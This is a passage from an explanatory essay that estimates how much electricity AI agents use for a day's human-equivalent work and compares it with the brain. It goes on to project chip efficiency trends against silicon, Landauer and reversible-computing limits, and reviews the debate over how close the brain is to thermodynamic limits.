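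The 10 kilowatt-hour estimate must be too low, since reading memory takes energy. The 250 kilowatt-hour estimate looks high. For a typical request, the method assigns 3.7 watt-hours to re-reading 153,355 stored tokens while writing 389 new ones. With that energy, an H100 running at 700 watts could read 63 terabytes, or about a megabyte per stored token for each new token written. Meta's largest Llama 3 model stores about half a megabyte per token, and many newer designs store less.

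### Paying for failures

An AI system that fails has still used electricity. If a share p of attempts succeed, the energy for each success is:

**energy per success = energy of a successful attempt + energy of a failed attempt × (1 − p) / p**

Failed runs can use more energy than successful ones because a stuck agent keeps trying. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes a successful run that took 80 minutes and a failed run on a harder task that hit its token limit after 187 minutes. The failed run used 2.4 times as much energy. At that ratio, a system that succeeds half the time uses 3.4 times the energy of one successful run for each task it completes, and a system that succeeds 90 percent of the time uses 1.3 times.

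Agents also waste energy on jobs that don't need them. In *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026), an agent used six times as much energy as a single model call to solve the same school maths problem. In 40 of 41 comparisons, the agent would have used more energy per success even if it had never failed. The agent did better where a single call solved at most a tenth of the problems.

### What to count on the human side

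The brain's 20 watts is only one possible baseline. A brain needs a body, which uses about 100 watts, and a person who works 40 hours a week needs energy for all 168. Hunner (2026) uses a figure of 12,712 kilowatt-hours for the electricity the United States generates per person each year, an average of about 1,450 watts.

| What is counted | Average power | Energy for the whole week divided by 40 working hours |
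|---|---|---|
| Brain | 20 W | 84 W |
| Body | 100 W | 420 W |
| US electricity per person | 1,450 W | 6,100 W |

The 20-watt figure is right for comparing a brain with a computer as thinking hardware. The bottom row shows the energy a society uses to support a person, leaving out petrol and heating fuel. Giving that person's job to a machine wouldn't save this energy, because the person would still be alive and using electricity.

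The machine's energy use needs to be measured as carefully as the human's. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) argues that efficiency comparisons are meaningful only when they state explicitly what they count. Almost any machine would look efficient if the comparison left out the energy for cooling its GPU but included all the energy used to support an American's lifestyle.

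### Measured energy on professional tasks

The best direct evidence comes from *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), which measured the energy that processors and memory used while five freely downloadable models did 220 tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks included preparing accounts and planning factory schedules. For each task, the study also had the work of an expert who hadn't used AI and the time it took. Another AI model compared each model's work with the expert's without knowing which was which.

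If the AI system's work was at least as good, Zeinali and colleagues credited it with the expert's time minus its own running time. If it was worse, the system got no credit, but its energy still counted. The strongest model, GLM 5.2, used 0.43 million joules per task and saved an average of 1.64 hours:

**430,000 joules ÷ 5,904 seconds = 73 watts**

The same calculation for some of their other results gives a wide spread.

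| System and work | Expert hours saved per million joules | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, all tasks | 10.7 | 26 W |
| GLM 5.2, architecture and engineering | 7.9 | 35 W |
| GLM 5.2, all tasks | 3.8 | 73 W |
| GLM 5.2, legal work | 1.5 | 185 W |
| GLM 5.2, compared with experts who used AI | 1.3 | 208 W |

Gemma 4 31B appears to use almost as little power as a brain, but it saved about a third less time per task than GLM 5.2. The row for legal work is based on only five tasks, and its statistical range is 65 to 1,900 watts.

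The measurements leave out cooling and power conversion. An overhead factor of 1.2 to 1.5 would raise the 73 watts to between 88 and 110. The AI judge is another weak point, since it agreed with human experts on only 23 of the 32 comparisons they checked. The tasks were also short and well specified, unlike most jobs.

In these tests, running the model Qwen3.6-27B on eight H100s instead of one cut the average completion time by 22 percent but used 3.24 times the energy. Each task therefore ran 1.28 times as fast but drew roughly four times the power. All eight chips kept drawing power while they exchanged data or waited for other programs to finish.

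### A day's work in 2026

Zeinali and colleagues' experts mostly needed hours rather than days. To estimate the energy an agent uses for a job that takes a person eight hours, one can multiply the number of tokens it uses by the energy per token. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a range of 7 to 30 million tokens for a day of analyst work, such as building financial models, with 15 million as a plausible middle value. These numbers come from what users paid for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, at an average of about $1 per million tokens.

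Most of those tokens are re-read input, which takes less energy than new input or output, so the energy per token has to be an average over all three. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, derived a factor for each kind from estimates for chat queries. Bahi lists his factors as 1,950 watt-hours per million tokens for output, 390 for new input and 39 for re-read input. The average for Vartziotis and colleagues' mix of tokens is 63 watt-hours per million.

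The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* used several methods to estimate energy use from eight weeks of one heavy user's records. The 3.2 billion tokens took about 170 kilowatt-hours, or 53 watt-hours per million tokens. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) started from a much higher estimate for long GPT-5 queries, and its factors average 295 watt-hours per million tokens for the same mix of tokens.

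The table turns each figure into average watts over the eight hours a person would have taken.

| Source of the energy per token | Watt-hours per million tokens | 7 million tokens | 15 million | 30 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoLogits, ignoring input | 10 | 9 W | 19 W | 38 W |
| The Climate Brink | 53 | 46 W | 99 W | 199 W |
| Couch | 63 | 55 W | 118 W | 236 W |
| Vartziotis and colleagues | 250 | 219 W | 469 W | 938 W |
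| *AgentDecarbonizer* | 295 | 258 W | 553 W | 1,106 W |

The best estimate is around 100 watts, in the middle of the table. At that power, the agent uses about 0.8 kilowatt-hours for the day's work, while a person's brain uses 0.16. The Climate Brink and Couch agree partly because both assume, among other things, that re-reading takes a tenth as much energy as reading something new. Neither measured the energy Anthropic's models use.

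A rough check supports them. GLM 5.2's tasks in *Joules-to-GDP* used an average of 119 watt-hours and $1.92 of rented hardware each, or 62 watt-hours per dollar. At $1 per million tokens, that is 62 watt-hours per million tokens. The forum post instead assumes that electricity accounts for about 7 percent of what customers pay, which implies 1,200 watt-hours per million tokens and more than 2,000 watts per worker. At the post's electricity price, GLM 5.2's electricity would be only 0.4 percent of the hardware cost, so 7 percent looks much too high.

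The 100-watt figure holds only if the work is good enough to use. If half the attempts failed and used as much energy as the successes, the figure would double to 200 watts. Harder work may also need more tokens. The forum post allows for up to about 70 million a day, which would take around 460 watts at The Climate Brink's rate. An hour of human checking adds only 20 watt-hours of brain energy.

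### Adding the energy of training

Before a model can do any work, a company has to train it by adjusting its parameters over trillions of tokens of text. Olin-Ammentorp finds that training a model with 10 billion parameters takes about as much energy as a 100-watt human body uses in its first 25 years, which is about 22 megawatt-hours.

Large models take much more energy to train. Meta reports that the biggest Llama 3.1 model took 31 million H100-hours. At 700 watts per chip, that is 22 gigawatt-hours, or the energy of a thousand human upbringings. A run that used a gigawatt for three months, which the largest data centres could now support, would take about 2 terawatt-hours, or the energy of 100,000 upbringings.

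A company can make any number of copies of a trained model, so the training energy per day of work depends on how much work all the copies do.

| Training energy | Spread over 1 million workdays | Over 100 million | Over 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 GWh | 22 kWh each | 0.22 kWh | 0.002 kWh |
| 2 TWh | 2,000 kWh each | 20 kWh | 0.2 kWh |

Ten million human-equivalent workers, each working 250 days a year, would complete 10 billion workdays in four years. At that scale, even the larger training run adds only a quarter to the 0.8 kilowatt-hours the agent uses for a day's work. If the model were used little, training would account for most of its energy. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues, 2026) cites an Amazon report that running models takes nearly 90 percent of their lifetime energy. On that basis, including training would raise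 the agent's 100 watts to about 111.

People can't copy their education to someone else, so the energy it takes has to be spread over one career. Spreading 22 megawatt-hours over 80,000 working hours adds about 270 watts to the power a person uses while working. Training a model that served only one person for that long would add far more, 270 kilowatts for the Llama model.

### One running copy and a whole data centre

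The 100 watts is an average over the time a person would take, and agents usually finish sooner. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents took 88 percent less time than people on the same tasks. At that speed, an agent that used 0.8 kilowatt-hours for a day's work would draw about 850 watts for 56 minutes.

GLM 5.2 used less power in Zeinali and colleagues' tests. Its tasks took 22.7 minutes on average, so each running copy accounted for about 316 watts of the power used by a server with eight H200 chips handling up to 20 tasks at once. Running just one copy would still require the whole server, whose chips can draw 5,600 watts.

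Data centres draw so much power because they run so many copies of AI models. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) estimates that the computers in Colossus 2, the largest data centre then operating, can draw 946 megawatts. That would run about three million copies of GLM 5.2 at 316 watts each. Some older estimates gave a similar figure, a gigawatt, for a single artificial brain.

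Bahi calculates that a billion short chat answers a day take an average of 14 megawatts. But if a billion people each gave agents ten tasks a day, the agents would use an average of about 63 gigawatts, close to the projected total for all the world's data centres in 2026.

### How much human work AI systems can do

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent did so on 2.5 percent of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

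METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimates this length at up to 27 hours for the best public models on tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. Models can therefore do tasks that take a person a day in some fields, though they still fail at most of the Remote Labor Index projects.

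Neither test reports energy use, and the top-scoring models may use much more than GLM 5.2. Even so, the results are strong evidence against Stiefel and Coggan's conclusion. With its arithmetic corrected, their method gives 8 × 10^13 watts as the power needed to match one person. If Claude Fable 5.2 used 100 kilowatts per human-equivalent worker, a thousand times the estimate above, that would still be 800 million times less than their figure.

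They could reply that freelance projects don't test the highest human abilities, or the capacity to keep learning on the job for years. Work that requires those abilities may need far more computation, but that wouldn't show that a machine must compute as much as a brain to do the work AI systems already do.

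## Projecting how far the power can fall

A machine built from 2026 AI chips would draw about 10 kilowatts to perform 10^16 operations per second, Kurzweil's figure for matching the brain's functions. To run on the brain's 20 watts, it would need chips 500 times as efficient, doing 5 × 10^14 operations per joule instead of 10^12. That would take about 18 years if AI chips kept improving at their recent pace, but ordinary silicon may have little room left for improvement by then.

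### How fast efficiency has improved

In *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, Koomey, Berard and colleagues collected the computing rate and full-load power of machines from ENIAC in 1946 to the computers of 2009. Operations per joule doubled every 1.57 years over that period, a trend now called Koomey's law. The trend predates microchips, and the doubling time was even shorter in the vacuum-tube era, at 1.35 years. Later, most of the gain came from shrinking transistors.

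After 2000 the pace slowed, and Koomey later put the doubling time at about 2.6 years. At that rate, the gain over ten years is 14-fold, compared with 83-fold at the earlier doubling time of 1.57 years.

AI chips have done somewhat better. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading chips has doubled about every two years. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which lists work up to September 2026, still gives roughly 40 percent a year. Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in machine learning hardware* found a doubling time of 3.0 years for GPUs used in machine learning and 2.7 years for GPUs in general. All these figures are based on peak rates from data sheets.

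Measured results from the past two years are mixed. On the Green500, which uses 64-bit arithmetic, efficiency has almost stopped improving. TOP500 (2025) lists the leader at 72.73 billion operations per joule, unchanged since November 2024, and by June 2026 the record had reached only 73.28 billion. The record therefore rose less than 1 percent in 19 months, whereas growth of 40 percent a year would have raised it 70 percent. The leading machines on the 2025 and June 2026 lists use the same Nvidia chip.

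Efficiency has risen much faster in AI work. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, report that early samples of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation when running the language model DeepSeek R1. The new chip's peak efficiency is at most about 50 percent higher, so most of the gain must come from elsewhere. Sharma points to faster memory and faster links between chips, which reduce the time the arithmetic circuits sit idle. This comparison covers only one model on one pair of systems, so it doesn't establish a trend, but it shows that useful work per joule can rise much faster than peak efficiency.

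### Years to brain-level efficiency

If the trend continues, the wait is easy to calculate:

**years = doubling time × log₂(efficiency needed / efficiency now)**

A 500-fold gain takes nine doublings, because 2^9 is 512. The table starts from 10^12 operations per joule and shows when each computing rate would need only 20 watts.

| Operations per second | Efficiency needed | Doubling every 1.57 years | 40% a year | Doubling every 2.6 years | Doubling every 3 years |
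|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 5 × 10^12 | 4 years | 5 years | 6 years | 7 years |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 9 years | 12 years | 15 years | 17 years |
| 10^16 | 5 × 10^14 | 14 years | 18 years | 23 years | 27 years |
| 10^18 | 5 × 10^16 | 25 years | 32 years | 41 years | 47 years |

A tenfold error in the brain's computing rate shifts the date by only five to ten years.

The starting point matters about as much. The R200's advertised peak for 4-bit numbers is 2.5 × 10^13 operations per joule. Reaching 5 × 10^14 from there requires a 20-fold improvement, which would take nine years at 40 percent a year. Starting from El Capitan's measured 64-bit efficiency requires an 8,200-fold improvement, which would take 27 years at that rate, and 64-bit efficiency is improving much more slowly.

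A human-equivalent machine becomes easy to power long before it is as energy-efficient as the brain. If computing efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, a machine that needs 10 kilowatts today will need 1.9 kilowatts in five years and about 350 watts in ten.

### Where ordinary silicon stops

No trend of this kind can continue forever. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far ordinary chips can go by adding up two unavoidable costs, switching the transistors and charging the wires between them:

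**energy per operation = (transistors switched × energy per switch) + (wires charged × length × capacitance per length × voltage²)**

The projection starts from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. The circuit needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at each step, so the minimum is 30 switches per operation. Control circuits could raise that to 3,000. For its other inputs, the projection uses a range of values that future chips might reach.

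| Input | Present chips | Range for the best possible chip |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 10^-16 J or more | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J |
| Wire capacitance per millimetre | 0.2 pF | 0.02 to 0.2 pF |
| Wire length per transistor | about 240 nm | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| Supply voltage | about 0.7 V | 0.1 to 0.6 V |

With every input in the middle of its range, the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules per operation. Ho and colleagues drew the inputs at random many times and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. Since the work of multiplying grows with the square of the number of digits, they divided by 16 to get 2.9 × 10^14 for 16-bit operations. That is 207 times the peak efficiency of Nvidia's H100. The uncertainty is about a factor of five in either direction.

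The H100 went on sale in 2022. At 40 percent a year, a 207-fold gain takes 16 years, so ordinary chips would reach the central estimate around 2038.

At that limit, 10^16 operations per second would take 2 watts with 4-bit numbers and 34 watts with 16-bit numbers. Under Kurzweil's functional estimate, silicon could therefore match the brain's efficiency, but probably only if short numbers are precise enough. It could not run a simulation that needs 10^18 operations per second on 20 watts, because that would take about 200 watts even with 4-bit numbers.

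The estimate is optimistic because Ho and colleagues counted only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits, not the long ones to memory. A job that keeps fetching data would therefore stay well short of the limit. On the other hand, they left out fundamentally different computers, such as those that compute inside the memory or recover the energy they use.

### The least heat for erasing a bit

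A limit lower than silicon's applies to any machine that erases information. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, published it in 1961.

Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the machine resets it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states have become one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total number of possible states of the cell and its surroundings to shrink, so the surroundings must gain at least as many as the cell loses. Physicists measure this with entropy, which is Boltzmann's constant k times the natural logarithm of the number of states. The cell loses k × ln 2, the surroundings must gain at least that much, and adding entropy to surroundings at temperature T takes heat equal to T times the entropy:

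**minimum heat per erased bit = k × T × ln 2**

With k = 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin and a body temperature of 310 kelvin, the minimum energy to erase one bit, kT ln 2, is 3.0 × 10^-21 joules, so a 20-watt brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Sandberg's 2016 paper gives 1.6 × 10^22, which implies 1.25 × 10^-21 joules per bit, less than half the correct value.

Cooling the computer lowers the limit but doesn't save energy overall. A refrigerator has to pump the heat back up to room temperature, and even a perfect one uses enough energy to cancel the saving.

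Present chips are far from this limit. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and discarding both destroys at most 32 bits, which must release about 10^-19 joules. That would allow 10^19 operations per joule, ten million times the 2026 figure for real AI work and about 35,000 times the limit Ho and colleagues estimate for silicon. Silicon can't get closer because a multiplication switches far more than 32 transistors, each transistor needs extra energy to work reliably, and the wires between them must also be charged.

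In 1985 the physicist Richard Feynman estimated that computers could in theory become 10^11 times as efficient. By 2009 their efficiency had risen by a factor of 4 × 10^4, according to Koomey and colleagues, which left a further factor of 2.5 million. In the blog post *Energy requirements of the singularity*, Sandberg expected computers to reach Landauer's limit around 2048. He based that date on the old doubling time of 1.57 years. If efficiency grew by 40 percent a year, a ten-million-fold gain would take until the 2070s, if silicon chips could improve that much.

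### Why speed costs energy even in an ideal circuit

An ordinary chip loses half of CV² each time it charges a wire because it connects the uncharged wire directly to the full supply voltage. A circuit can avoid most of this loss by raising the supply voltage gradually, so that the wire's voltage stays close to it.

Suppose the supply charges a wire of capacitance C to voltage V at a steady rate over a time t, through a resistance R. The current is CV/t. Resistance turns current into heat at a rate of current² × R, so the total loss is:

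**(CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) × CV²**

Moving the same charge in twice the time halves the current, which cuts the heating rate to a quarter. But the heating lasts twice as long, so the energy lost is halved. If each step takes time t, the energy lost per step is proportional to 1/t. The circuit does 1/t steps per second, so its power is proportional to 1/t², the square of its speed. The cube law for ordinary chips depends on lowering the voltage along with the clock speed, but this square law holds at a fixed voltage.

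Take a wire with a capacitance of 1 femtofarad, a resistance of 10,000 ohms and a supply of 1 volt.

| Charging time | Energy lost | Power if repeated continuously |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 5 × 10^-16 J | depends on the clock |
| 1 nanosecond | 10^-17 J | 10 nW |
| 10 nanoseconds | 10^-18 J | 0.1 nW |

Ten slow circuits can do the work of one circuit ten times as fast, and together they use a tenth of the power. This is one physical reason for a brain-like machine to have many slow parts. The supply also has to take the charge back when the wire returns to zero, and the circuits that do this lose some energy.

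### Computing without erasing

Slow charging removes the loss in the wires, but a machine must still dissipate at least Landauer's minimum energy for each bit it erases. Reversible computing avoids this loss too by using only steps that the machine could undo.

The inputs to most ordinary logic gates can't be recovered from the output. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. One such gate leaves its first bit unchanged and flips the second if the first is 1, so applying it twice restores the original pair.

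A long calculation made of such gates fills the memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would produce the heat the design is meant to avoid. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that the machine can copy out the answer and then run the whole calculation backwards, which returns the memory to its starting state without erasing anything. This takes at least twice as many steps and requires memory to hold the intermediate results in the meantime.

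Takahashi and Hayashi prove that a machine supplied with blank memory can copy any amount of information into it with almost no heat, provided it works slowly enough. But blanking the memory beforehand takes energy, and any estimate of the saving must include it. Sandberg adds that a reversible machine must still use energy to correct its errors, because this means erasing the bits that flipped by accident.

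As in ordinary chips, leakage sets a best speed, and running slower than that wastes energy. Ho and colleagues give figures that imply about 1.3 × 10^-13 watts of leakage for a good modern transistor. If one such transistor leaks while the example wire charges, the best charging time is about 280 nanoseconds, and the loss is 7 × 10^-20 joules, about 7,000 times less than with sudden charging. With an older type of transistor that leaks 6.5 × 10^-9 watts, the best time is just over a nanosecond, and the loss is only about 30 times less than with sudden charging. Both figures assume a perfect power supply.

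A charging time of 280 nanoseconds is hundreds of times longer than an ordinary chip's clock step, so the machine would need hundreds of times as many circuits to compute at the same rate. That makes no sense at present prices, since by Ho and colleagues' figures for 2023, an H100 cost ten times as much as the electricity it would use over five years. Reversible computing will be worthwhile only if circuits become very cheap compared with electricity, or if heat is the limiting factor. Designers would also have to rework their circuits so that signals arrive in sync.

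### Computing with currents inside the memory

A less radical way past the limit for ordinary silicon is to compute inside the memory, so that the model's parameters don't have to move. An analogue in-memory chip has a grid of wires with an adjustable resistor at each crossing, and the conductance of each resistor represents one parameter. The chip applies the input numbers as voltages along the rows. Each resistor passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance, which multiplies the input by the parameter, and the currents add up in each column.

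Noise limits the precision of analog circuits. A current consists of separate charges, and when N of them carry a signal, their number varies at random by roughly the square root of N. Telling 2^b levels apart therefore takes about 2^(2b) charges, so each extra bit of precision quadruples the energy. Going from four bits to eight raises the number of charges from about 256 to about 65,000, while in a digital multiplier it only quadruples the work.

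If each charge uses 0.1 electronvolts, or 1.6 × 10^-20 joules, an analogue multiplication takes at least 4 × 10^-18 joules at 4 bits and 10^-15 joules at 8 bits. By the central estimate for silicon, a digital chip would take 2 × 10^-16 joules at 4 bits and about 9 × 10^-16 joules at 8 bits. The analogue circuit could therefore be some 50 times as efficient at 4 bits, but it has no advantage at 8 bits. A real analogue circuit also uses additional energy to convert its currents back into digital numbers.

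### Whether the brain is near its physical limit

The brain does something similar, since its synapses store information where they use it and pass on noisy, graded signals. People have long disputed how close it comes to the best possible efficiency. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, claimed that the brain is about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about brains and computer hardware, argued that the factor is closer to ten when the brain is compared with the limit for ordinary machines.

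Cannell first argues that a reliable machine must use far more energy than Landauer's minimum, because heat can flip bits by accident. The chance of a flip is about e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy that holds the bit in place. At 0.1 electronvolts, a bit flips about 2 percent of the time. At 1 electronvolt, which is more than 50 times Landauer's minimum, it flips about once in 10^17 times.

He then treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which needs that energy to pass a bit to the next. At 1 electronvolt per tile, sending a bit one millimetre takes about 100 femtojoules (10^-13 joules). Real chip wires use 10 to 100 femtojoules over the same distance. He estimates that the brain has a billion metres of wiring, which would need about a watt to carry 10 bits per second. For the synapses, he assumes 8-bit precision and applies the noise argument, which gives 10^-15 joules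 per signal and 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain. On these figures, a machine of the same kind would need at least about one or two watts to do the brain's work.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply from 2023, disputes each step of Cannell's argument. Holding a bit securely takes energy, but a machine could recover all but Landauer's minimum when it erases the bit. A machine also doesn't have to multiply with noisy currents. The minimum energy for a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers is 0.32 electronvolts, while Cannell's analogue multiplication needs about 6,000. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

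Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional, irreversible computers, which do lose all of that energy, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. He added that almost nobody works on reversible machines. This narrows his claim a great deal, to one about engineering.

A prize contest on Cannell's claims revealed a deeper problem with the wire argument. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reprints the main replies. Steven Byrnes, one of the winners, pointed out that when the voltage at one end of a short wire rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, the voltage along the whole wire rises with it. The wire doesn't copy a bit from tile to tile, so no energy is needed for a series of copies.

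Ege Erdil, who also worked on the silicon estimate, suggested testing the claim on a real cable, and a commenter called spxtr did the calculation. A 100-metre coaxial cable carrying 1 watt loses 0.906 watts as heat and can carry up to 160 billion bits per second. The loss is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of the 10 femtojoules that Cannell treated as a lower bound. The cable is as thick as a broom handle, so it couldn't be used inside a chip, but a lower bound set by physics would apply to it too. The contest's organiser was very sympathetic to Cannell at first but became much more sceptical.

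Cannell's figure matches real chips because of the voltage that engineers use today. A wire with a capacitance of 0.2 picofarads per millimetre takes about 100 femtojoules per millimetre to charge to 0.7 volts. At 0.1 volts it would take about 2 femtojoules per millimetre, which is below his bound.

In Lennie's energy budget, a spike uses 2.4 billion molecules of ATP and reaches about 17,500 synapses, or 137,000 molecules per synapse. At roughly 8 × 10^-20 joules per molecule, that is 10^-14 joules per synapse, about ten times Cannell's minimum for a synaptic signal and about 4 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. So Cannell and Yudkowsky were both roughly right about the limit each had in mind. But spikes account for only a small part of the brain's energy use. Dividing the full 20 watts among 10^14 signals per second gives 2 × 10^-13 joules per signal, 200 times Cannell's minimum,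 so his factor of ten understates how far the brain is above that minimum.

Jess Riedel and David Wolpert, two physicists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed for Carlsmith's review, also doubted that the brain is close to the fundamental limit. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate roughly five bits. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert says that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along an axon.

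### What the dispute means for machines

If Cannell is right about conventional hardware, chips will match the brain's energy efficiency only near the end of their development and won't greatly exceed it afterwards. The most efficient chips would resemble the brain, with many slow circuits, each beside its own memory. Cannell uses this to argue against a scenario in which an AI system rewrites its own program and becomes vastly more capable within days on its existing hardware. His physical argument addresses only part of that scenario, because better software can also reduce the number of operations a task needs. He concedes that his case about software is "softer and less quantitative".

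If his critics are right, the laws of physics allow machines millions of times as efficient as the brain. Building them would require reversible circuits, or wires that lose almost no energy, such as superconductors, and nobody has built a large computer with either. For the next decade or two, the limit for silicon is therefore a better guide to a machine's power consumption than Landauer's limit.

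A machine can be worth running even if it is less efficient than the brain. At $80 per megawatt-hour, the electricity for a 10-kilowatt machine costs 80 cents an hour.
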